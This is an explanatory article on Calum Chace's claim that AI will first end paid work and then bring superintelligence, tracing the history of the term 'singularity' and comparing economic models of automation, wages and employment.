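# The Two Singularities: The Claim That AI Will First End Paid Work and Then Surpass Human Intelligence This Century

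## What the two singularities are and where the idea came from

The "two singularities" are two breaks in human history that the British writer Calum Chace expects artificial intelligence (AI) to cause this century. The economic singularity, which he expects first, is the moment when machines can do every paid task better, faster and more cheaply than people. The technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, and the changes that follow. Those changes would be too fast and too large for unaided humans to comprehend.

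The phrase "two singularities" is mostly Chace's. He spent thirty years in business, as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, before he became a full-time writer and speaker. The two claims have a wide literature, most of which doesn't use his phrase, and a reader can accept either claim and reject the other. Economists were arguing two centuries ago over whether machines could replace labour, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence in 1965.

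### What Chace claims

Chace's *Two Singularities* (2015), a blog post of 3 September that introduced his book *Surviving AI*, describes both events. Chace defines the technological singularity as the moment when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, becomes a superintelligence and starts to change the planet faster than unaugmented people can follow. He thought this was probably decades away, though quite likely within the century. He proposed also calling the automation of most jobs a singularity, and expected it to happen well before the technological one.

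Chace chose a word as strong as "singularity" because of the society he feared automation would leave behind, not just because of job losses. Technological unemployment is the lasting joblessness that follows when machines replace human labour. Many people expected a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a work requirement, to solve it. Chace thought even the United States would accept UBI quickly once most of its people were undeniably unemployable. But he worried that most people would then live on state payments, while a small minority owned most of the wealth and carried on all the economic activity. He credited capitalism and liberal democracy with two very good centuries, but doubted that they would work as well after automation and found it very hard to see what should replace them.

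A year later, Chace (2016) put the claim more bluntly in *The Economic Singularity*, a post announcing his book of the same name. He wrote that within a few decades most humans would be unemployable, because AI systems and robots would do anything people can do for money "cheaper, faster and better". The book's subtitle was *Artificial intelligence and the death of capitalism*, and the economist Robin Hanson, discussing it in *On Economic Singularity*, called this a strong claim. Chace's 2018 book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities*, covers both events and treats a singularity as a point where conditions are so extreme that the normal rules break down.

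Chace (2025) gave the fullest short statement of the idea in *Forbes* on 28 September 2025. He argued that automation has now reached knowledge work, and that the new jobs it creates won't necessarily go to humans. He thought the hard problem would be losing income, and that people would cope well enough with losing the meaning jobs provide, since few get much meaning from theirs. He also made what can be called the avalanche claim, that employment will stay high until the last human-only tasks are automated and then collapse quickly.

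The thesis depends on other technologies besides AI. Robotics matters most, because the claim covers all paid work, including manual tasks that software alone cannot do, such as stacking warehouse shelves. In 2016 Chace found it hard to see how humans would still be doing most factory and warehouse jobs a couple of decades later. Cheap energy matters for supporting people after paid work ends. Chace expects energy costs to fall towards zero as solar power replaces fossil fuels. With labour costs gone too, goods would become so cheap that the owners of the machines could bear being taxed to support everyone else, though he has since allowed that land and raw materials will still cost something. The 2015 post also treats human enhancement as a danger, because the rich minority might separate itself from everyone else "cognitively and physically too". Chace described this outcome using the historian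 Yuval Harari's two classes, the gods and the useless. The 2025 essay leaves enhancement out.

### A definition that has moved

Chace has defined the economic singularity differently almost every time, and his dates have moved as well.

| Text | What the economic singularity is | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chace, 2015 | A break after which society needs an entirely new form of economy | Job automation within three decades |
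| Chace, 2016 | Most humans become unemployable | The next few decades |
| Chace, 2018 | Many people become unemployable, and economic and social systems need an overhaul | This century |
| Chace, 2025 | No jobs remain for the vast majority of humans | 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" |
| Chace, 2026 | For every task a human might do for money, some machine does it cheaper, better and faster | Perhaps the 2030s |

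Some of this is a change of emphasis, since the "cheaper, faster and better" formula already appeared in 2016 as the reason people would be unemployable. But the definitions describe different things, so an economy could meet one without meeting another. The 2015 version concerns institutions, the 2016 and 2025 versions concern employment, and the 2026 version compares machines with people task by task. An economy might need replacing when a third of adults cannot find work, long before machines outperform people at every task. Machines might also be cheaper at every task while people still held jobs that governments subsidised, an exception Chace himself allows in 2026. The 2026 wording is the strictest and the easiest to check, because one substantial paid task that humans still do more cheaply would show that the moment had not yet come.

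The dates have changed less than they seem to have. The first forecast covered the three decades from 2015 to 2045, which include both 2040 and the 2030s. In 2025 Chace noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all suggested this decade, but he thought that was too soon because human inertia slows automation.

The expected gap between the two singularities has changed more. In 2015 he expected the economic one to come "well before" the technological one, but by 2025 he expected a gap of only "a few years". The stricter definition also narrows the gap. People are paid to do nearly every kind of intellectual work, including AI research, so a world where machines do every paid task better than people already has AGI or something very close to it. The looser 2016 version, in which most people are unemployable, could arrive with much less capable AI.

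### The word before Chace

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity yield an infinite density. An event horizon surrounds the centre, forming a boundary that no signal from inside can cross. Writers on the future tend to confuse the two, and when they say we can't see past the singularity, they mean the event horizon.

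John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, usually gets the credit for first applying the word "singularity" to human affairs, but the evidence is thin. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus traced the claim to its only source, a tribute to von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He was paraphrasing, so the word may have been Ulam's rather than von Neumann's.

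In 1965, Good described the mechanism but did not call it a singularity. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

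The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the name "singularity" to the mechanism, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same range in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk seventeen years later. That range ends in about four years.

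Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He read von Neumann's remark as describing ordinary progress, which did not meet this definition. Chace's economic singularity does not meet it either, but Vinge's paper described the same sequence twenty-two years before Chace did. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the Singularity approached, until truly productive work belonged to a shrinking elite and the old predictions of "true" technological unemployment finally came true. He considered this a symptom of the coming Singularity, while Chace calls it a singularity in its own right.

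The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word, above all with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected AI to match humans around 2029 and put the Singularity at 2045, when he thought machine intelligence would greatly exceed all human brainpower combined. He predicted steady exponential progress that would end with people merging with their machines, whereas in Vinge's version the human era ends.

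### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change.** Technological progress feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can read off the dates of future inventions. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.
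- **Event horizon.** Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict it at all, because predicting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as good. This is Vinge's school.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds that technology has improved can improve technology further, which closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. Good belongs here, and so does Yudkowsky.

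The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict the world of 2099 denies both that the future is unpredictable past some horizon and that smarter designers would break the trend by speeding it up. Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, in which "the Singularity" is just an unspecified huge event that eccentric people believe in.

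Chace draws on all of the serious ones. His 2016 post relies on exponential improvement, and his technological singularity relies on AGI becoming superintelligence. His 2015 post relies on an event horizon, which is awkward to combine with forecasts of what lies beyond it. The distinction matters because evidence for one is often no evidence for another. For example, a long record of faster chips supports accelerating change but does little to show that AI will improve itself explosively.

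Specialists have since moved towards the narrower term "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from Good's argument and examines the returns on using intelligence to create more intelligence. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by how much of the supply chain AI has to improve to cause runaway progress: software alone, software and chip technology, or those two plus chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip plant.

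### Why an exponential never becomes infinite

The singularity is the point where a hyperbolic curve goes vertical. People often describe the curve as exponential, but exponential curves never go vertical. The two kinds of curve differ by a single exponent.

Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where k sets the pace and e measures how strongly progress speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^e. If e = 0, the growth rate is k for ever. A then grows exponentially, and though it becomes enormous it is finite at every date anyone can name. If e is greater than 0, the growth rate itself climbs as A climbs. Solving the equation from a starting level A0 gives

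A(t) = (A0^(−e) − ekt)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e k A0^e), and at that date A is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

If A0 = 1, k = 0.1 a year and e = 0.5, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.1 × 1) = 20 years. If e = 0, it never comes, although both curves initially grow at 10% a year.

| Years from start | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
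| 10 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 7.4 | infinite |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbola takes 5.9 years to double the first time, 4.1 the second and 2.9 the third. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. In 1996, Yudkowsky used a steeper case of the same equation, with e = 1, as an illustration. If computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, the doubling times add up to four years.

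The curves are almost indistinguishable early on, as the first row of the table shows, so anyone trying to date a singularity this way can't tell them apart from a short run of data. The date is also very sensitive to e. Reducing e from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the blow-up from 20 years away to 100.

Economists know this equation from growth models. Nordhaus describes one in which new knowledge depends on the resources that go into invention, raised to some power. If that power exceeds one, the growth rate of output tends to infinity. He adds that empirical economists have not taken this prospect seriously, because productivity growth has not accelerated and the model leaves out diminishing returns to invention. If the formula reaches infinity at some date, it must stop describing the world before then. That is a fair reading of "the normal rules stop working", and it does not require anyone to believe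 in an infinite quantity of technology.

Chace's economic singularity is the point at which machines become cheaper than workers, which doesn't require a blow-up. If a machine costs a hundred times as much as a worker for some task, its cost halves every two years, and the wage stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper after a little over thirteen years of ordinary exponential improvement. So Chace's statement that machines are improving at a "faster-than-exponential rate" affects when his first singularity would arrive but has little bearing on whether it would. Whether an intelligence explosion would happen, however, depends almost entirely on the size of e.

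### Other economic singularities

Several writers have used "singularity" in a different sense, to describe a change in the economy. Hanson, among the earliest, used it for a jump from one exponential growth rate to a faster one, with growth remaining finite. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, distinguished a familiar slow mode of economic growth, in which people's impatience limits investment, from a fast mode in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted at least two past singularities, the arrival of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. According to the passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, another such jump would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, and the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen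 years, would double in a week to a month. (The multipliers actually give about three weeks to three months.)

Nordhaus also defines the Singularity in terms of growth, as a boundary that computing and AI cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. Whether this happens depends on how readily information can substitute for everything else, such as labour, energy and raw materials. His tests, published in a journal version in 2021, suggested that it was not near. He places the boundary at superintelligence, the point where humans become "economically superfluous", and so combines the two events that Chace wants to keep separate.

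According to Reason's *In Defense of Freelancing*, a hostile review by an Uber driver, the journalist Steven Hill uses "economic singularity" for a slump he expects, in which the economy implodes from too few jobs and too little consumer demand because a technological elite has captured the best of the wealth. People tend to associate his term with platform work because his book *Raw Deal* attacks Uber, Airbnb and other platforms that replace employees with freelancers, though its publisher also advertises its warning about robots and AI making millions of workers obsolete. Kevin Morris, editor of *Electronic Engineering Journal*, holds a view somewhere between Hill's and Chace's. In Futurism's *New Futurist Fear*, he describes the economic singularity as the moment when machines surpass human abilities in the workforce, and asks who could then afford what they make.

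The Chinese economist Cai Fang has taken the term from Hill and widened it. According to Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, a recent article by Cai defines it as the threshold past which AI replaces jobs, worsens the distribution of income and weakens consumer spending, which hurts growth through both supply and demand. Cai adds an "employment singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human skills so far that education in its current form no longer helps people find work. He thinks changes in education and stronger social protection could prevent both, whereas Chace thinks the end of jobs is almost inevitable and is hopeful only about what follows. Without a definition, "economic singularity" can therefore mean either an explosion of output or a collapse of spending.

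Chace says he coined the term "economic singularity", but the dates don't settle whether he did. Nordhaus's paper is dated 1 September 2015, two days before Chace's post, although *Surviving AI*, the book the post promoted, had come out at the end of July. Hill's book was on sale by 8 November, when Washington Monthly's *Drive By* (2015) reviewed it, and since books take months to produce, he had probably settled on his wording before either of the others appeared in print. The three meant different things by the term, and nothing suggests that any of them borrowed it from another. Chace can fairly claim to have spread the term in the sense of an end to jobs. Others now use it that way, including the blog dw2 (2024). Its post *Disbelieve?* says the approach of the Economic Singularity means that automation will generally do the new tasks, as well as the old ones, better than people.

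The claim is far older than any of these names for it. Skidelsky (2013), in *The rise of the robots*, traces it to David Ricardo, Karl Marx and the Luddites who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and argues that their fear, wrong for so long, must be right in the very long run. People who discussed the technological singularity were arguing about the claim well before Chace. Hughes (2008), in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity*, complained after that year's Singularity Summit that people there could freely predict paradise or extinction, but anyone who suggested social policies for a time when robots take most of the jobs was treated as a "socialist throwback". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity Economics* (2010) contains nearly all of Chace's argument: automation reaches white-collar work, change outpaces the workforce's ability to adjust, mass unemployment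 follows, and society needs a new economic paradigm. Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* warned of mass unemployment and economic collapse, and Ford discussed the book in Worrall's *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (2015) three months before Chace's post.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a leading economist, is an example of someone who held one of the two claims without the other. According to Nordhaus, Simon believed in 1965 that computers would, within his time, be able to do anything a man can do. Yet he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much, and nearly all of the gain to go to workers. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to assume that the share of national income going to the owners of capital would stay roughly constant. If machines can duplicate people, that share can rise, and so can the pace of growth.

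## The argument that machines will end paid work

Chace's 2016 book built its case on three premises, which Hanson quoted in his review:

1. Machines can, in principle, do the cognitive and manual tasks that make up people's jobs.
2. Machines are approaching or overtaking people's ability to take in, process and pass on images and natural language.
3. Machine intelligence is improving exponentially, at a rate that may slow a little but will stay very fast.

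Chace wrote that anyone who grants all three must accept that it is at least possible for machines to automate most jobs within a few decades and leave a large minority of people, perhaps a majority, without paid work. By 2025 he was making a much stronger claim, that the day will "inevitably come" when machines beat people at every paid task, unless people stop improving them or improvement meets a "silicon ceiling", a level of ability that machines cannot exceed. He ruled out stopping on the grounds that the incentives to continue are overwhelming, but he gave no argument against a ceiling.

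Cost is a separate hurdle, because a machine can be better than people at a task and still be more expensive. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a commentary on an economic model of full automation, cites an estimate for tasks that computer vision can already do. According to that estimate, employing people would still make economic sense decades from now, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

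Hanson replied that all three premises could have been true for centuries. He argued that people have been slowly but exponentially approaching full automation since the first machines, and that there may be centuries still to go. The premises imply progress toward full automation, but not how much remains or how fast it is happening, so they can't be used to predict a date. A reader commenting on the review made the same complaint about the word "exponential", pointing out that the S&P 500 share index has grown exponentially for over a hundred years, but at less than 10% a year.

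Hanson also pointed out that exponential technological progress is compatible with a fairly constant rate of job losses. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power lets machines take over the work of another 3% of employees. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, only 3% of employees have to find something else to do in each period. Jobs would vanish quickly only if machines were already close to being able to do a large share of them.

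Hanson complained that Chace's main evidence that this time is different was a set of impressive demonstrations, and that people had offered the same evidence in every earlier automation boom. The premise about perception and language is much easier to accept now than it was in 2016. But *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, which Chace published in mid-2026, concedes that AI is not yet taking over entire jobs at scale. The main reason it gives is that AI systems lack common sense. Hanson had offered Chace a bet on that ability ten years earlier.

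### The lump of labour

Economists have usually answered arguments like Chace's by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either way somebody has to do the extra work. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of cash machines in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew.

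Chace accepts all of this as an account of the past, but he argues that the new jobs need not go to people. If machines are better and cheaper at the new work too, the economy can keep growing without employing anyone.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs down into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than anything in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They argue that innovation creates no new tasks at this level and only recombines old ones. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and choosing whether to try again. People could do all of this long before language models existed. If so, a machine that can do every atomistic task could do any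 new job as soon as someone invents it, while a machine that can't do one of them leaves an opening for people in every job that requires it.

The lump of labour objection therefore works well against the idea that automation in general destroys jobs, but it is much weaker if automation is complete, as Chace predicts.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is a stronger objection because it applies even if machines are better at everything. Under this principle, a worker who is worse at every task can still gain by doing the one where the disadvantage is smallest.

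Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 20 care visits, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The machine gives up five reports for each visit it makes, while a person gives up only one. If twenty people switch from writing reports to making visits for an hour, they free the machine to write 100 reports in that time. The number of visits stays the same, and there are eighty more reports. Employing people therefore remains worthwhile however good the machines become, as long as there are not enough machines to do everything.

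But the wage may be tiny. If a machine rents for $400 an hour and makes 20 visits in that time, each visit costs $20, so nobody will pay more than $20 an hour for a human carer who makes one visit an hour. If the rental falls to $10, the carer can earn at most $0.50 an hour. The maximum wage is always one-twentieth of the rental, so what the carer earns depends on how scarce machines are.

The drop from $20 to $0.50 exaggerates the harm in one respect. If reports and visits sell for what it costs to produce them by machine, their prices fall with the machines' rental price, and an hour's wage still buys one visit or five reports. The carer on $0.50 can afford less only of things that machines have not made cheaper, such as land and perhaps energy and raw materials. Because housing and food both require land, that can be enough to make a wage too low to live on.

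A common, stronger version of the comparative advantage argument holds that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humans, as humans might with ants, because its own time has better uses. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, as a formal version of this idea. Restrepo does find that human work keeps a positive value, but he also corrects a misreading of David Ricardo, who devised the principle. Ricardo's example implies that at least one of two trading countries will specialise, but does not guarantee that both will. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. Machines would be the large country, producing both reports and care visits, and human carers would have to match the machine price.

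That price stops mattering if customers refuse to accept a machine. Thompson and colleagues use sport as their example, because people watch athletes for the human struggle, which no amount of computing power can supply. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 447* (Clark, 2026), that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts people will move into checking what machines do and into craft work that customers value because a human did it. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might keep for people even when machines could do them.

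Chace and Restrepo both doubt that people would keep preferring human workers. In 2016 Chace granted that machines have no empathy but thought they could fake it very well, citing patients' affection for Paro, a robotic baby seal. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. Korinek and Suh add that it may become hard to defend using human judges if AI judges prove much fairer. Even if the preference lasts, wages depend on how many people compete for the work. A few thousand athletes can earn a great deal because few others are good enough to compete with them. If half the workforce moved into care and hospitality, competition would lower the pay of carers and waiters.

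### When wages rise and when they collapse

Most economic models of how automation affects wages across the whole economy start from a framework that Restrepo developed with Daron Acemoglu, which treats production as a collection of tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do the automated ones. Automating another task has two opposite effects on wages. The *productivity effect* raises them, because cheaper production increases demand for the tasks that people still do. The *displacement effect* lowers them, because the people who lost the task compete for the remaining ones. New tasks also appear, but labour keeps its share of national income only if they appear quickly enough to make up for the tasks that machines take over.

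Korinek and Suh take this framework to its limit. They rank atomistic tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the amount needed for the most demanding task machines can do grows exponentially. They also assume that tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. For example, a restaurant cannot make up for missing cooks by hiring waiters.

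In this model people are well paid while they are scarce. Let K be the amount of capital (machines and everything else that people can build) and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does one unit of a task. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%. The table shows their equations' results for that case when tasks are strong complements, with output and wages expressed as multiples of their levels without automation.

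| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% and above | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

For most of the transition, automation is very good for workers, who collect most of the gains because they do the steps that all the cheap machine work depends on. Once machines do more than 83% of tasks, there are too many people for the steps that remain, and wages fall by about 85% while machines take over another 8% of tasks. By the end, some people again do the same tasks as machines, for the same pay.

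The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises wages by making labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model in plain language, stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives, because automation goes too fast. The values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations imply two critical speeds. If the share of tasks that machines can't do shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation speeds up wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth, and above 18% wages collapse.

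They simulate four cases. For the two in which machines reach AGI, they take the dates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks beyond machines | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise indefinitely, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
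| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The business-as-usual case formalizes Hanson's point that computing improves exponentially while jobs change at a steady pace. Unlike the AGI cases, it assumes that the difficulty of human tasks has no upper limit. Korinek and Suh think there might be a limit because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. If machines pass that limit, wages collapse however much people save and invest. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit and enough very hard tasks remain. A limit on what computer chips can do would have a similar effect if it kept some important tasks out of machines' reach.

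Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, investment eventually stalls and automation outpaces it. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, however, technology improves so quickly that wages rise, although labour's share of income still falls. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but their model does not combine them.

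### What human work is worth after AGI

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts where Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios end. His two main assumptions are that machines can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or "compute", and that compute grows without limit. He then divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not have to. He suggests hospitality, design and the arts as examples of supplementary work.

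He concludes that machines will eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did one part of it, that part would hold back the economy by staying the same size while everything else grew. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work will not be automated because it is not important enough. In the paper, it is only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work might never be automated. His argument also gives little reason to expect good pay for such work, which stays with people only because so many are available to do it that their wages are below the cost of the compute.

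The value of a person's work then depends on how much compute it saves:

wage = (price of a unit of compute) × (compute needed to replicate the person's work)

In the example of care visits above, an hour of care saves a twentieth of a machine-hour, so the carer earns a twentieth of the machine's hourly rental. The formula caps wages while output grows with total compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If machines had a hundred times the computing capacity of all human workers together, labour would receive at most about 1% of income.

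Nevertheless, Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. His proof is that a group of people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If markets are competitive and they choose not to, they must be earning at least as much outside it. This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. In the table above, wages fall from nearly seven times their starting level back to where they were with no automation, and Restrepo also compares his final wages with an economy that has no compute. Neither result guarantees that people will earn as much as they do now. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might leave workers worse off, and they note that the argument assumes only compute and labour are scarce. Restrepo accepts that a zone without AGI would have to compete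 with the machines for land and energy, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

His figures also suggest that the ability to automate everything could arrive well before there are enough machines to do it. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, all the world's computers would have matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far less computing than a brain for some tasks, such as arithmetic.

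### Would jobs disappear all at once?

Chace's avalanche claim, that employment will hold up until the end and then collapse, relies on the same economics his critics use against him. Demand is elastic, so as long as people can do some paid tasks that machines cannot, there will be jobs for almost everyone, though people will have to change jobs more and more often. He thinks anyone who expects unemployment to rise gradually, profession by profession, commits the lump of labour fallacy.

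Korinek and Suh's model supports part of this argument, since workers do well in it for a long time and then very quickly do badly. But in the table the collapse begins when 17% of tasks are still beyond machines, so wages would fall well before machines could do the last human-only tasks. Neither this model nor Restrepo's includes unemployment, because everyone who wants work finds it at some wage. Low wages would lead to the "full unemployment" that Chace predicts only if something also stopped people working, such as a minimum wage, a welfare payment worth more than the job, or pay too low to live on. Wages would therefore be a better early sign of the collapse than the unemployment rate, which could stay low until very late.

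Chace also assumes that people can move to whatever work remains. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Machines overtake the less skilled workers first, and their pay drops to what a machine earns, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. This resembles the profession-by-profession decline that Chace rejects. It is also easier to believe than a world in which a laid-off warehouse worker can retrain for any job that machines can't yet do.

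Restrepo's model gives the clearest test, because he works out two opposite paths to full automation.

- **Compute is the constraint.** Machines could do the work, but there are not enough of them. They take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing, and people have time to move. Nobody's wage jumps, and total wages rise throughout.
- **Algorithms are the constraint.** There is plenty of compute, and firms automate a task as soon as somebody discovers how. Wages and employment jump when that happens, and when machines learn the last task that a group of workers can do, the group's pay falls at once.

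An avalanche requires the second path, and machines must also learn the last tasks of nearly every occupation at about the same time. In Restrepo's model, the second path alone leads to separate shocks that hit different workers at different times. But Chace has a reason to expect the shocks to come together. If common sense is the one thing machines lack, and people rely on it in every job, then a breakthrough in common sense would remove the last obstacle to automating every job at once.

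Narayanan disagrees that AI will end paid work. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal technology", meaning that it may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but will spread through the economy the way electricity did. In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026, he argued that no milestone a company could reach in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Firms would still have to fit AI into their existing systems, professions would have to pass on knowledge that nobody has written down, and legislators would have to change laws that forbid some uses. He expects this to take decades.

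He also thinks that ability is a poor guide to usefulness. If an AI agent succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it succeeds 70% of the time but fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. His team found that the reliability of leading models improved by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. AI may also speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If AI did all the coding instantly, an engineer could complete at most 50% more projects in the same time.

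Chace expects competition to overcome such delays, including the human inertia that he blames for slowing automation today. In the scenario that takes up much of *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, several companies release agents that can do any task without supervision. Aggressive firms dismiss most of their staff, and their rivals have to follow quickly or go bust. Countries that ban the agents become uncompetitive, and almost all relent within a year. The Carnegie Endowment treats how quickly firms will adopt AI as one of the main disputes in the debate about AI and jobs. Some people think that unreliable systems and the difficulty of reorganising firms will slow adoption, while others fear that competition from firms built around AI will speed up layoffs.

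*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples. It argues that AI is less like the personal computer than like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that even a slow transformation can be unlike any earlier one.

Competition tends to overcome inertia, because a firm that refuses to change will lose business to one that doesn't. It gives firms less reason to adopt unreliable agents, because a firm gains no advantage by replacing its staff with agents that sometimes delete its records. Competition also can't immediately supply the computers needed to run the agents. If every firm tried to replace its staff in the same few months, they would bid up the price of compute, which would raise the wage at which people are still worth hiring. Korinek and Suh reach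 the same conclusion when they suppose that a large block of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate. At first people go on doing all of them, because nobody has built the necessary computers, and wages fall only as the computers arrive. The collapse could still take just a few years, but Chace's few months would require agents that are reliable from the start and enough spare compute to run them.

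### Would the economy shrink?

In the 2016 book, Chace also predicted that job losses would damage the whole economy. He argued that as more people lost their incomes, demand would fall faster than automation could cut prices, and contraction was "pretty much inevitable". Others have since told similar stories. Euronews (2026) described one by the entrepreneur Alap Shah and James Van Geelen of the research firm Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on 2026 layoffs at companies using AI and the "global intelligence crisis" that followed.

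Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because an economy depends on average demand, not median demand. If ten people earn $50,000 each and machines then double the economy's output, the one who owns the machines might receive $910,000 and the other nine $10,000 each. The median income would fall by 80%, but the average would rise from $50,000 to $100,000. There would be more money to spend, and it would buy different things. Supermarkets might close while builders of yachts and data centres prosper, but total output need not fall.

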